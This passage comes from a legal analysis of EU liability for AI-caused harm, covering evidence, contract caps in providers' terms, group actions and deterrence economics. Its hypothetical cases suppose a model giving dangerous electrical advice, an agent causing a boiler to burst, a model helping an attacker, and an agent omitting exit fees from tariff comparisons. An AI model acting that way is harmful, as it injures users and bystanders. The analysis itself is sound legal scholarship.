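The injured person has almost none of this evidence. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell warns that efforts to gather it may fail unless companies along the supply chain cooperate, and that opening the "black box" may not help if nobody can explain what is inside.

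Repeated tests avoid part of that problem, because they can measure how often a model fails without anyone having to explain why. But the results may not exist yet. Under Article 9, a defendant may have to compile new documents from evidence it already has, but it probably does not have to run a million new tests. A court might instead appoint an expert under national law and order the provider to give that expert access to the right version of the model.

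Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep detailed records of how they tested and changed a model, partly to protect themselves in court. An integrator that has recorded every change can show that a failure began with the provider's update; otherwise, it may have to pay for a defect it didn't cause.

### The three cases

The customer in case A has fairly simple facts to prove. The log records the question and the answer, and the customer touched the wire soon afterwards. If the retailer's product data described the wire wrongly, the model may only have repeated the mistake, and the claim against the US company would probably fail. If the data were correct, repeated tests could show that the model was the likely cause. The proposed directive would probably not have helped, because the customer acted on advice. Under the Product Liability Directive, the customer can use both Articles 10(3)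 and 10(4), if the court accepts that a dangerous answer can be a defect.

The family in case B may not need any of these tests to win against the heating company. A court must presume a defect if a product causes damage through an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, and a boiler that bursts while heating a house is very similar. If the heating company supplied the boiler together with the agent, it would then have to prove that the product was not defective.

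That presumption does not show that the model was defective. To win against the US company, the family needs the command log, the system prompt and access to the model version that was running that night. The heating company holds much of this evidence and will readily provide whatever shifts the blame to its supplier. The family will find it harder to obtain evidence suggesting that the heating company's own instructions were the cause.

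In case C, the US company may have the attacker's conversations, and the police may have the attacker's computer. In France and Spain, victims can join criminal proceedings and gain access to the evidence. The relatives can then find out what the model produced for the attacker, but they also have to show what would have happened without the model. The attacker might have found the same instructions in a textbook or got them from another model.

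The relatives do not have to prove that the attack would have been impossible without the model. If the attacker had a 20% chance of success alone and a 50% chance with the model's help, the probability that a successful attack depended on that help is (50 − 20)/50, or 60%. This would be enough in Ireland, and probably under Article 10(4) if the relatives could establish a defect. But there are hardly any comparable attacks from which to estimate these chances, unlike the boiler agent's 100,000 uses. The US company's experts could put the attacker's chance of success without the model at 40%, which would reduce the probability from 60% to 20%, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

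## Can model providers pass liability to their customers by contract?

The heating company in case B may end up paying for nearly all of the damage, even if the evidence shows that the US company's model helped cause the boiler to burst. When the heating company bought access to the model, it accepted terms of service, which usually limit what a provider owes its customers. These terms cannot reduce the family's rights under product liability law. Whether they bind the heating company depends on national contract law, and often on which country's law the provider has chosen.

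### What a contract can do against the injured person

Article 15 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires member states to ensure that neither contracts nor national law limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person. The two companies therefore cannot agree that only one of them will be liable to the family, and the heating company cannot make the family give up its rights when it buys the boiler. The recitals give financial ceilings as an example of a limit that national law may not set. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products at €70 million or more, and Germany chose €85 million. Removing these caps could matter in case C, where one defect may have contributed to many deaths.

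Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage each owe the victim the whole sum, though the victim can collect it only once. Suppose the family's losses come to €600,000 and the heating company can pay only €100,000. If the US company is also liable, the family can collect the other €500,000 from it. The risk that one company goes bankrupt therefore falls on the other rather than on the victim.

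Article 15 protects only claims under the directive, so other rules decide whether a company can exclude its liability for negligence. But the contract between the two companies would not normally affect a negligence claim by the family, who never agreed to it. The same is true of the relatives in case C. The attacker presumably accepted the US company's terms, but could not waive the rights of the people who died.

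### Recourse and the waiver for small software makers

Once the heating company has paid the family, Article 14 lets it seek recourse from the other liable companies "in accordance with national law". The article doesn't set each company's share. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal also left recourse to national rules. Germany's 1989 product liability act, which still governs older products, divides the cost mainly by how far each company caused the damage, unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

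Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product has no right of recourse against that company if it waived the right by contract and the software company was a microenterprise or small enterprise. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a ten-person subsidiary of Google would not qualify.

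The protection depends on the software company's size when it put the component on the market. A start-up that released a model when it had 30 employees keeps the protection for that release even after it grows to 300. If it later changes the model substantially, the changed version may count as a new product, and the start-up may by then be too big to qualify.

The waiver does not stop the family from suing the start-up directly and recovering full compensation from it. To protect itself, the start-up would also need an indemnity, a promise by the heating company to cover such claims. Article 12(2) does not mention indemnities, so their validity depends on national law.

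### Whether a large provider can obtain a waiver

The best-known model providers are far too big to qualify. An integrator could argue that Article 12(2) would be pointless if companies of any size could obtain waivers, so lawmakers must have meant to forbid them for larger companies. Recital 54 gives this argument some support. It justifies the rule as a way to help small software companies innovate, and adds that such agreements "should be allowed", which suggests that they need permission.

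The better reading is that a large provider can obtain a waiver or a cap wherever national law permits one. Article 12(2) prohibits nothing. The only ban, in Article 15, concerns liability "in relation to the injured person", whereas recourse is a claim by one company against another. Articles 12(1) and 14 both leave recourse to national law. Article 3 stops countries from changing the level of protection for consumers and other natural persons, but the victim has the same protection whichever company finally bears the cost. Under Recital 54, a waiver is acceptable because the maker of the finished product is liable to the victim anyway, which is equally true when the supplier is large.

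Article 12(2) still has a purpose on this reading, because it guarantees that small companies' waivers hold in every member state, even where a court would otherwise strike them out. Large providers have no such guarantee. Hacker's proposal to ban terms that greatly reduce recourse would have prevented large providers from using such waivers, but it lapsed with the AI Liability Directive. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question because the new rules do not apply yet.

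### The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral

Developers still cap their liability, as they did when Fernandez compared their terms in 2023. The business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral now all limit it to the customer's fees over the previous 12 months.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build on its Claude models. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record kept by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, confirms the 12-month cap. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* dates the preceding version to 31 May 2025, and that version shows how OpenAI drafted the surrounding clauses. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* covers the French company's main business terms of 25 September 2026. Customers who get Mistral's models through a cloud company or reseller instead accept Mistral AI's *Partner-served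 deployment terms* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | No date in the text | Cap: 1 January 2026; other clauses: 31 May 2025; service terms: 13 November 2026 | Main terms: 25 September 2026; partner terms: 28 May 2026 |
| Cap on what the provider owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Partner terms: death or injury caused by negligence, fraud |
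| Warranty of performance | None ("as is") | The service matches its documentation | Main terms: none ("as is"); partner terms: the product matches its documentation |
| Provider indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies provider for | Claims about its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims about its application, its content or use in breach of the terms | Use in breach of the terms; under the partner terms, also claims about its own products |
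| Examples of banned uses | Breaches of the usage policy, training competing models | Illegal uses, bypassing safeguards | Partner terms: illegal uses, bypassing moderation, cloning voices without consent |
| Law for EU business customers | Irish | Irish | French by default |

Mistral applies French law by default, according to ConductAtlas' *Governing law for all other customers is France*. Anthropic sends disputes with European customers to a single arbitrator in Dublin. OpenAI's May 2025 terms also required arbitration, by video, in writing, or in person in San Francisco or another agreed place.

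The providers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not injury claims. If a publisher sues the heating company because the model infringed the publisher's copyright, the provider will usually take over the defence and pay any damages. The heating company has no such promise if the family sues over the burst boiler.

The indemnity a customer gives the provider can leave the integrator worse off. OpenAI's May 2025 terms required customers to cover any third-party claim related to their own applications, without the liability cap. If the family had sued OpenAI, OpenAI could have required the heating company to cover the claim. The indemnity in Anthropic's terms is narrower and does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. A heating company could use that exception if Anthropic had breached Article 55 of the AI Act.

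Small differences in wording could decide a recourse claim. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. It also protects affiliated companies, which matters because European customers sign with an Irish subsidiary, while the model's manufacturer may be the US parent. OpenAI's May 2025 cap limited only "each party's" liability "under the agreement". A customer could have argued that it did not protect the US parent against a recourse claim based on product liability law, although a judge might have rejected that argument as strained.

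Mistral's partner terms are more favourable to customers on injuries, because they do not limit Mistral's liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. The heating company would argue that this includes recourse for money it paid to an injured family, but it would still have to prove that Mistral was negligent.

All three providers also make customers responsible for how they use the output. Anthropic's customers must warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for the actions of its agentic features and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. An integrator that ignores such a restriction weakens its recourse claim and may trigger the indemnity.

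Customers who buy a model through a cloud platform may still be subject to the developer's terms. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* pass on conditions from xAI and Meta, and those companies can enforce the conditions themselves.

Small customers have little influence over these terms. Until September 2026, Mistral's customers could object to a material change and keep the old terms for up to 12 months. ConductAtlas reports that for most changes they must now accept the new version or stop using the service before it takes effect.

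### Who bears a €2 million loss

Suppose several boilers burst and the victims recover €2 million from the heating company. It had paid the US company €60,000 in fees over the previous year, and the contract caps each company's liability to the other at that amount. Without the contract, national law would have divided the loss equally, and the heating company would have recovered €1 million from the US company. Under the cap, it recovers €60,000 and bears the other €1.94 million before insurance.

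The victims might sue the US provider instead. If the contract caps both sides' liability, the cap then limits how much the provider can recover from the heating company, unless the heating company has also given an uncapped indemnity for claims about its product.

| Contract terms | Victims collect from the heating company | Victims collect from the US company |
|---|---|---|
| None, with equal shares under national law | Heating company bears €1 million, US company €1 million | Heating company bears €1 million, US company €1 million |
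| Mutual cap of €60,000, no indemnity | Heating company bears €1.94 million, US company €60,000 | Heating company bears €60,000, US company €1.94 million |
| Mutual cap of €60,000, uncapped indemnity from the heating company | Heating company bears €1.94 million, US company €60,000 | Heating company bears €2 million, US company nothing |

With only a mutual cap, most of the loss stays with whichever company the victims choose to sue, so a provider has good reason to want an indemnity as well. But an indemnity is worth no more than the heating company's assets and insurance. If the heating company is bankrupt, the US company still owes the victims the full sum.

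The heating company might not recover even the €60,000. All three providers also exclude indirect or consequential losses, and the US company might argue that these include compensation paid to other people. The heating company would reply that injuring someone is a direct result of supplying a dangerous component. The limit typically applies to all claims together, so if another boiler bursts a month later, there may be nothing left to recover.

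Insurance would reduce the heating company's loss but might not eliminate it. A policy that pays up to €1.5 million would still leave the company with a loss of €440,000, assuming the insurer does not claim the €60,000 for itself. An insurer that takes over the recourse claim will normally face the same cap.

### Terms that courts may refuse to enforce

Consumers have the strongest protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Its list of potentially unfair terms includes those that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury. If the retailer in case A had capped its liability at €100 in its website terms, the cap would fail against the product liability claim because of Article 15, and almost certainly against a negligence claim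 because of the 1993 directive.

The 1993 directive matters even more where the Product Liability Directive does not apply, for example if an AI agent empties a customer's savings account. Mistral has separate *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area*, and OpenAI has *Europe Terms of Use* for individuals. The 1993 directive does not protect people who use AI for their trade. If a self-employed electrician relies on the repair assistant at work and suffers a shock, Article 15 still protects the product liability claim, but national law governs any claim for a lost contract.

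The EU has no general law on unfair terms between businesses. The Data Act controls some terms that one company imposes on another, but only those about access to data, its use and related duties. It does not cover terms that divide the cost of damage such as a burst boiler.

German law comes closest to filling the gap. Section 307 of the civil code invalidates standard terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage, and it protects businesses too. Germany's highest civil court decided in 2007 that a seller could not use standard terms to exclude all liability towards another business, because the exclusion also covered injuries caused by negligence and losses caused by gross negligence. If a company breaches a contract's essential duties, its standard terms usually cannot limit its liability to less than the typical and foreseeable damage. Compensation for burst boilers could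 easily exceed a year's fees of €60,000, and a provider that sells agents to control machinery should foresee this.

German courts also normally strike out an excessive term entirely instead of reducing it to the most that the law allows. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" does not usually prevent this. The heating company in the example could then recover the US company's full share of €1 million.

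Anthropic and OpenAI, however, choose Irish law, and EU rules let businesses choose the law that governs their contract. A country's mandatory rules still apply if everything else about the contract is connected with that country, but a contract between a German customer and an Irish subsidiary is also connected with Ireland. Most German lawyers do not think Germany's rules on standard terms between businesses override a valid choice of foreign law. German law might therefore govern the heating company's basic right to recourse, and Irish law the validity of the cap. Irish courts give businesses much more freedom to limit liability than German courts do, particularly for services.

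Mistral's choice of French law may give customers, such as a German integrator, a better chance of overturning its liability cap than those of its American competitors. Under the French civil code, courts disregard a term that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance and, in a standard contract, a non-negotiable term that creates a significant imbalance. A company guilty of gross negligence also cannot normally rely on a cap.

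### Agreements required by the AI Act

Some contracts in the supply chain will need more than providers' standard terms. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies components or services for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

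If the boiler agent counts as high-risk, a contract that only supplies the model "as is" would therefore not be enough once the high-risk rules apply in August 2028. The heating company might need to know how the model behaves during long tasks and have access to test it with pressure limits. The company has a right to information under Article 53 whether or not the agent is high-risk.

None of these rules specifies who pays after an accident. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms for Article 25(4) agreements, but the article covers cooperation, not compensation. The heating company could use a missing or incomplete agreement as evidence that the US company should pay a larger share of the compensation. A well-drafted agreement could instead help the US company by recording that it had warned the heating company to fit a separate cut-off.

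Contracts can also require customers to give the provider information. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms*, Mistral's customers must report serious incidents to the company within 48 hours and cooperate with safety measures that AI laws require. A provider needs such reports to meet its own duties under Article 55, since it may not otherwise learn of an incident.

### Whether customers should bear the loss

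The argument for these terms is that the integrator controls how people use the model. The heating company could have fitted a mechanical cut-off for much less than the cost of an accident. It also knows how many boilers it controls, so it can buy suitable insurance and include the premium in its prices.

The US company may know much less. Suppose it has ten customers. Nine use its model to write advertisements, and the tenth, the heating company, uses it to run boilers, with a 1% chance each year of causing a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €20,000 a year. If the US company had to bear that loss and charged everyone the same, each customer would pay an extra €2,000 a year, and the advertising firms would subsidise the boilers. With a cap on the US company's liability, the heating company pays for its own risk and the advertising firms pay less. Anthropic's terms describe the limits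 on liability as an essential part of the bargain.

The case against contract terms that pass liability to customers starts from the fact that the provider controls the model and knows more about it than they do. An integrator cannot sensibly price a risk that only its supplier knows about.

A single flaw can also affect many integrators. If it causes a €2 million loss at each of five companies, the total is €10 million. If each company pays its own victims and its contract caps the provider's liability at €60,000, the provider contributes at most €300,000, or 3% of the total. This may weaken the provider's incentive to look for the flaw. The five companies must each insure against it, although their insurers know less about the model than the provider does.

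Economists would normally expect two well-informed businesses to assign each risk to the one that can manage it at lower cost. This reasonably describes a carmaker negotiating with OpenAI, whose May 2025 agreement gave an individually agreed order form priority over the standard terms. But a small heating company that clicks "I agree" accepts the standard terms without negotiating. It could look for another supplier, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all cap their liability at 12 months' fees.

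The caps make more sense for accidents that depend on the integrator's choices, such as leaving out a cut-off, than for defects that only the provider could have discovered. A fairer contract would remove the cap if the provider knew of a dangerous weakness and did not disclose it. German law would often remove it anyway, because a company that knowingly hides a danger has probably been at least grossly negligent. A German customer that accepts Irish law may have to negotiate for the same protection.

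## Group claims when AI harms many people

Contracts and causation matter only if somebody sues, and when an AI product causes each user only a small loss, probably nobody will. Suppose a comparison website builds an agent on the US company's model to switch households to cheaper electricity tariffs. The model tends to leave out exit fees, and 200,000 consumers each lose €40. Together they have lost €8 million, but it would not make sense for any of them to hire a lawyer to recover €40.

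The EU's main law on group claims is the Representative Actions Directive, which since June 2023 has required every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers.

### Who may sue, for whom and over what

Under *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, only a qualified entity can bring a group claim. This is usually a consumer organisation, though countries may also approve public bodies. An organisation that wants to sue in other member states must be non-profit, have worked publicly on consumer protection for at least 12 months, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. Each country sets its own criteria for domestic lawsuits.

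The entity sues on behalf of consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It can sue any business, and the directive does not require that business to have had a contract with those consumers. A model provider that sells only to other companies can therefore be a defendant.

The business must also have broken one of the nearly 70 EU laws listed in the directive's first annex, in a way that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. The list ranges from air passengers' rights to data protection.

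A qualified entity can ask for an order to stop the unlawful practice, an order to pay, or both.

| | Order to stop | Order to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that consumers lost something | Not needed | Needed where the law behind the claim requires it |
| Proof of carelessness | Not needed | Depends on the law behind the claim |
| Consumers' agreement | Not needed | They must opt in, or be free to opt out |
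| Consumers living in other countries | Need not register | Must opt in |

The directive supplies only a procedure, so a court can order payment only if another EU or national law already gives the consumers a right to it. The directive does not allow punitive damages. An entity can start with a cheaper lawsuit for an order to stop the practice and ask for money later, because the first lawsuit keeps the consumers' time limits from running out. A final decision that the company broke the law also counts as evidence in later claims, even in another member state.

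### How AI laws joined the list

Article 6 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have added it to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. Under the European Commission's updated text, a claimant could also be someone acting on behalf of several injured people. The fit was a little awkward because the Representative Actions Directive applies to companies that break listed laws, while the proposal mostly set rules for how courts handle evidence and causation, which a company can hardly break. The Commission presumably wanted qualified entities to be able to use those rules to help prove claims for a whole group, but the proposal's withdrawal ended that plan.

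Product liability has been on the list from the start. The entry still names the 1985 law, but under the new Product Liability Directive, references to the old law count as references to the new one.

The AI Act is also on the list, and the European Commission's *Article 110* page shows that the Act itself made the addition. Mondaq's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the addition applies. The Act's duties for new models began to apply a year earlier. An entity suing over a breach in spring 2026 could point out that the directive covers infringements that ended before the lawsuit began, and the provider would answer that the Act was not yet on the list when the breach occurred.

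### Whether a breach of the model duties is enough

Article 110 adds the whole AI Act to the annex. For some other laws, it lists only the articles that protect consumers, such as Articles 5 to 7, 10 and 11 of the e-commerce directive. A qualified entity could therefore argue that lawmakers meant to include the duties on model providers, since they could easily have left them out.

The provider's best reply is a recital that says the directive covers listed laws only "to the extent that those provisions protect the interests of consumers". The dispute about whether the model duties protect individuals at all therefore matters here too, but this test is easier to meet. The entity only has to show that a duty protects consumers as a group, even if it gives no individual consumer a right to damages. The duties to evaluate a model and mitigate its risks probably meet this test if millions of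 consumers use products built on the model, but the duty to have a copyright policy probably does not, since it protects authors and publishers.

The provider could also argue that only the Commission may enforce the model duties, and that a judge in Graz who orders new safety tests would be doing the Commission's job. A Dutch case against X, formerly Twitter, weakens this argument. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission is the only public authority that can enforce this duty. In October 2026 an Amsterdam court allowed a group claim based on the duty to proceed, and did not treat the Commission's role as a reason to reject the claim. The court has not yet decided whether X broke the duty or owes anyone money, and Dutch group actions are not confined to the EU's list.

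A stop order against a model provider therefore seems possible. It might require the US company to run an evaluation it skipped, or to stop supplying the model for certain consumer products until it has done so.

### Which law would carry the €8 million claim

An order to pay is harder to get, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation.

| Legal basis | Claim against the website | Claim against the US company |
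|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | No, because the loss is purely financial | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act duties on model providers | No, unless it is also a model provider | Stop order possible; payment only if national law compensates the loss |
| EU rules on digital service contracts | Yes for a repair of the service; damages depend on national law | No, because consumers have no contract with it |
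| EU rules on unfair commercial practices | Yes, if the website misled consumers | Only if it misled consumers itself |
| Data protection law | Only if unlawful use of personal data caused the loss | Only if unlawful use of personal data caused the loss |
| National negligence law | Possible in some countries | Possible in some countries, but difficult in Germany |

The rules on unfair commercial practices look most promising, because they require countries to give misled consumers access to compensation. If the website promised that its agent "always finds the cheapest deal", the qualified entity can compare that promise with the results. *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the gap between advertised and actual performance as powerful evidence.

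That claim is against the website. The US company would also be a defendant only if it had advertised to consumers in a similar way, perhaps by claiming that agents built on its model do not make mistakes with money. Otherwise the website would have to pay the €8 million and then seek recourse, though its contract probably caps recovery at a year's fees.

National negligence law is a more direct route to the US company. If the company knew that its model overlooked fees but did not say so in its documentation for integrators, a French court could treat the omission as a fault and order compensation for financial loss. In Germany, the protective-purpose rule would probably block such a claim.

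### The Netherlands, Germany and Ireland

When a group claim seeks payment, each country decides whether its own residents must sign up to be included (opt-in) or are included unless they leave (opt-out). When each consumer has lost only €40, this choice can determine whether anyone brings the case. If 5% of the 200,000 consumers opt in, the claim is worth €400,000, compared with €7.84 million if 2% opt out.

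Commercial funders often pay for these lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. Particle News' *Austrian-Backed Collective Action Filed in Hamburg Targeting Meta's Off-Platform Tracking* reports a share of 9.5% in a German claim. At that rate, a funder would receive about €745,000 from the opt-out version of the electricity claim and €38,000 from the opt-in version, which would not pay for much expert evidence.

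| | Netherlands | Germany | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| How residents take part | Opt-out | Opt-in, until three weeks after the hearing closes | Opt-in |
| Outside funding | Allowed; the court checks the funder's influence | Allowed, up to 10% of the proceeds | Largely barred |
| Evidence from the other side | Specific documents, if the claimant has a sufficient interest | Court can order disclosure and fine a company that refuses | Broad exchange of relevant documents |
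| Claimants other than consumers | Yes, including companies | Firms with fewer than 10 staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets | No |

Ireland would be an obvious place to sue if organisations could use commercial funders there, since many US technology companies serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries and Irish courts are used to ordering extensive disclosure. Without such funding, an organisation needs donations or public money, and will often seek only an order to stop the conduct. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties sought such an order against Microsoft over advertising data in 2025, in the first case under Ireland's 2023 law on representative actions.

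The Representative Actions Directive has one advantage over the Product Liability Directive in all three countries, because under it courts must be able to order disclosure from third parties as well as from the defendant. The qualified entity must first produce the evidence it can reasonably get. An entity that sues only the website could then ask for the US company's test results, subject to national procedure and confidentiality rules.

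### Claims against AI and platform companies in 2025 and 2026

The first group actions over AI have mostly been about training data. In spring 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia warned the company on 30 April and then asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop it (heise online, *Urgent decision*). The court refused on 23 May, finding on a preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data. The training began four days later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

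A Dutch foundation called SOMI tried again in Schleswig-Holstein at the end of June. The court rejected its application on 12 August for lack of urgency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*. Neither ruling was a final judgment on whether the training was lawful. But an order to stop training helps much less once the training is done, because a developer cannot easily remove one person's posts from a finished model.

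MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI went on to claim damages for German users in February 2026, partly over the training and partly over the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot. The design claim is closer to model liability because it concerns what an AI product does to its users.

In February 2025 SOMI filed four actions in Germany against TikTok and X. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release from SOMI's lawyers, says the actions rely on the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act. At that point the AI Act was not yet on the directive's list, and its first few provisions, including the bans, had applied for only three days.

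On 30 April 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a claim that the foundation SOMI had brought against X for German users. SOMI wanted at least €750 for each user, over tracking and over a software fault that let outsiders link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses (Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR*). Under the German procedure, a court first decides whether the company is liable and who qualifies, and an administrator then checks each person's entitlement and pays out. This works only if the claims are alike. The Berlin court decided that these were not, because the harm, and whether it deserved compensation, could differ from user to user (MLex's *X sees lawsuit over GDPR breach allegations dismissed in Germany* (2026)).

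The same foundation had more success against the same company in Amsterdam. SOMI (2026) announced on 22 October that the court had admitted its claim for Dutch users and appointed it as their exclusive representative. The court defined three groups: people whose data leaked, people who saw unlawfully targeted advertisements, and users affected by the alleged breach of the systemic-risk duties. This division makes differences between users easier to handle. A year earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on group claims for non-material harm in a separate case against TikTok. CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* (2025) suggests that the decision makes privacy claims easier to bring.

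All these defendants deal directly with the users in question, and none of the claims concerns harm a model caused through another company's product. For now, a model provider that runs a popular chatbot faces more risk from group claims than one that only sells access to businesses.

The electricity claim might succeed even under the Berlin court's approach, because every consumer lost the same €40 for the same reason.

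### The objection about abusive lawsuits

Businesses fear that funders will use group claims to extract settlements. In SOMI's failed claim against X, for example, which sought €750 per user, every million users added €750 million, although many may never have noticed any harm. A company with a 10% chance of losing €750 million might rationally pay up to €75 million to settle, before counting its lawyers' fees. Simmons & Simmons call AI a priority area for claimant firms and litigation funders, partly because so many people use the same model.

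The directive partly addresses this objection. The losing side pays the winner's costs, courts can dismiss manifestly unfounded cases early, and a funder may not back a claim against its competitor. Courts have applied such checks. X challenged SOMI's ability to afford its case and its independence from its funders, and in May 2026 the Amsterdam court made SOMI prove both before letting the claim go ahead.

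A commercial funder may still prefer a quick settlement to a larger payment later, even if the organisation it supports is non-profit. Courts must review settlements, but each country decides whether they can reject one solely because it is unfair. The objection is much weaker when the loss is real and easy to measure. Nobody will bring 200,000 separate lawsuits over €40 each, so without a group claim the companies responsible would keep what they gained from their mistake.

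### Victims outside the directive

Companies and public bodies cannot benefit from the directive, even when they suffer the same loss as consumers. The European Commission designed the proposed AI Liability Directive for "any type of victim", but adding it to the list would have helped only consumers to sue as a group. A large company may not need that help. *Amsterdam company sues OpenAI over data sharing* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch data company Icecat is suing OpenAI for €155 million in lost licensing revenue. A bakery that lost €40 through the electricity agent does need help, and whether it can join a group claim depends on the country.

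In *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, Nikiforov (2026) criticises a related mismatch. The AI Act repeatedly mentions risks to "persons or groups of persons", but the Representative Actions Directive offers redress only to consumers, and data protection law only to identifiable people. Employees whom a management tool unfairly marks as unreliable are a group in the AI Act's sense, but they are not acting as consumers at work.

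In case C, this distinction could divide the victims. Suppose the attack takes place at a railway station. A tourist killed there probably counts as a consumer, even without having used the US company's model, because product liability law is on the list and protects bystanders. A ticket inspector killed there was working, so a qualified entity might be unable to represent the inspector's family, who would then have to sue separately.

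The injuries also differ. One family has lost a parent who earned its whole income, another has lost a retired grandfather, and a third victim has survived with burns. Under the Berlin court's approach, their claims for money would hardly count as alike. Different national laws may also apply, because the attack harmed people in several countries. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that qualified entities can bring a joint action in one court. But a widow in Poland would still have to opt in to a claim in Amsterdam, and the judge might have to apply Polish law to it.

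The relatives could use a group action for the questions they have in common, such as whether the US company skipped an evaluation. Germany has a separate procedure in which a court decides such questions for everyone who registers, and each person then claims individually. Handling these questions together would mainly save money on evidence. If expert tests of the model cost €500,000, no family could easily afford them alone, but 50 families sharing the cost would pay €10,000 each.

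A group claim would not save time. SOMI sued X in Amsterdam in August 2024 and needed 26 months to establish that it could bring the claim. A family that has lost its main income may do better to sue alone, especially since its loss, unlike a loss of €40, is large enough to interest a lawyer.

A stop order could be useful earlier, because a qualified entity can seek one before anybody has died. If researchers showed that the US company's safeguards were easy to bypass, a consumer organisation could ask a court to restrict the model provisionally. It would still need evidence that the company had broken Article 55, and the company holds most of that evidence.

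## Could compensation rules deter catastrophic risk?

A stop order can make a model provider more careful before anyone has died. The prospect of paying compensation may do so too, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The European Commission gave this as one benefit of liability rules when it proposed its directive in 2022. The incentive should work reasonably well for burst boilers, but it is much weaker for an attack like the one in case C, where the damage could be many times what the US company could pay.

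### What a safeguard is worth to the company

In the standard economic account, a company pays for a precaution if it costs less than the compensation the company expects to avoid by taking it:

private benefit = Δp × q × min(L, A)

Here Δp is how much the precaution lowers the chance of harm, and q is the chance that a claim succeeds if the harm occurs. L is the loss, and A is the most that the company and its insurers can pay. The formula uses the smaller of L and A because a company cannot lose more than it has.

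Suppose the US company could add a safeguard that lowers the chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.5% to 0.4%. The attack would cause €500 billion of damage, the company could pay at most €50 billion, and the victims would have a 30% chance of winning. The safeguard would then save the company an expected €15 million in compensation (0.1% × 30% × €50 billion) and prevent an expected €500 million of damage to society (0.1% × €500 billion). If the safeguard cost €100 million, adding it would leave the company €85 million worse off, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost.

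The table shows how much three changes in the law would help. The new figures are invented too.

| Change | Effect on the figures | Value of the safeguard to the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | q = 30%, A = €50 billion | €15 million |
| Strict liability | q rises to 60% | €30 million |
| €20 billion of compulsory insurance | A rises to €70 billion | €21 million |
| Damages doubled | L rises to €1,000 billion | €15 million |
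| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | q = 60%, A = €70 billion | €42 million |

Strict liability raises q because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, though they must still show that the model contributed to the attack. But a fault rule can sometimes give a company more reason to be careful. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company that takes proper care escapes liability under a fault rule, whereas under strict liability proper care only makes liability less likely. If a court would regard the safeguard as part of proper care, adding it removes the company's whole expected bill of €75 million (0.5% × 30% × €50 billion).

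That advantage depends on a judge knowing what proper care requires. A fault rule gives a company little reason to invent a safeguard that nobody else uses, because no court would blame the company for leaving it out. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes this a main argument for strict liability. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and he argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a negligence rule would only make developers adopt well-established practices.

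Compulsory insurance adds to the money available and changes when the company pays. An insurer covering the extra €20 billion would expect to pay out 0.5% × 30% × €20 billion, or €30 million, without the safeguard and €24 million with it. If the insurer passes on the difference, the company saves €6 million on its premium now, instead of avoiding a loss that may never happen.

Doubling the damages changes nothing here, because the company could not pay even the original sum. Higher damages would matter more for an attack whose damages the company could pay. Suppose 10,000 people die and courts award an average of €300,000 for each death, a total of €3 billion, although society would spend €3 million to prevent each one. Raising the awards to €3 million per death would make the same safeguard worth €9 million to the company instead of €900,000. European awards for a death can be low. German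 courts, for example, start from about €10,000 for a close relative's grief and add compensation for lost financial support.

### Defendants who cannot pay

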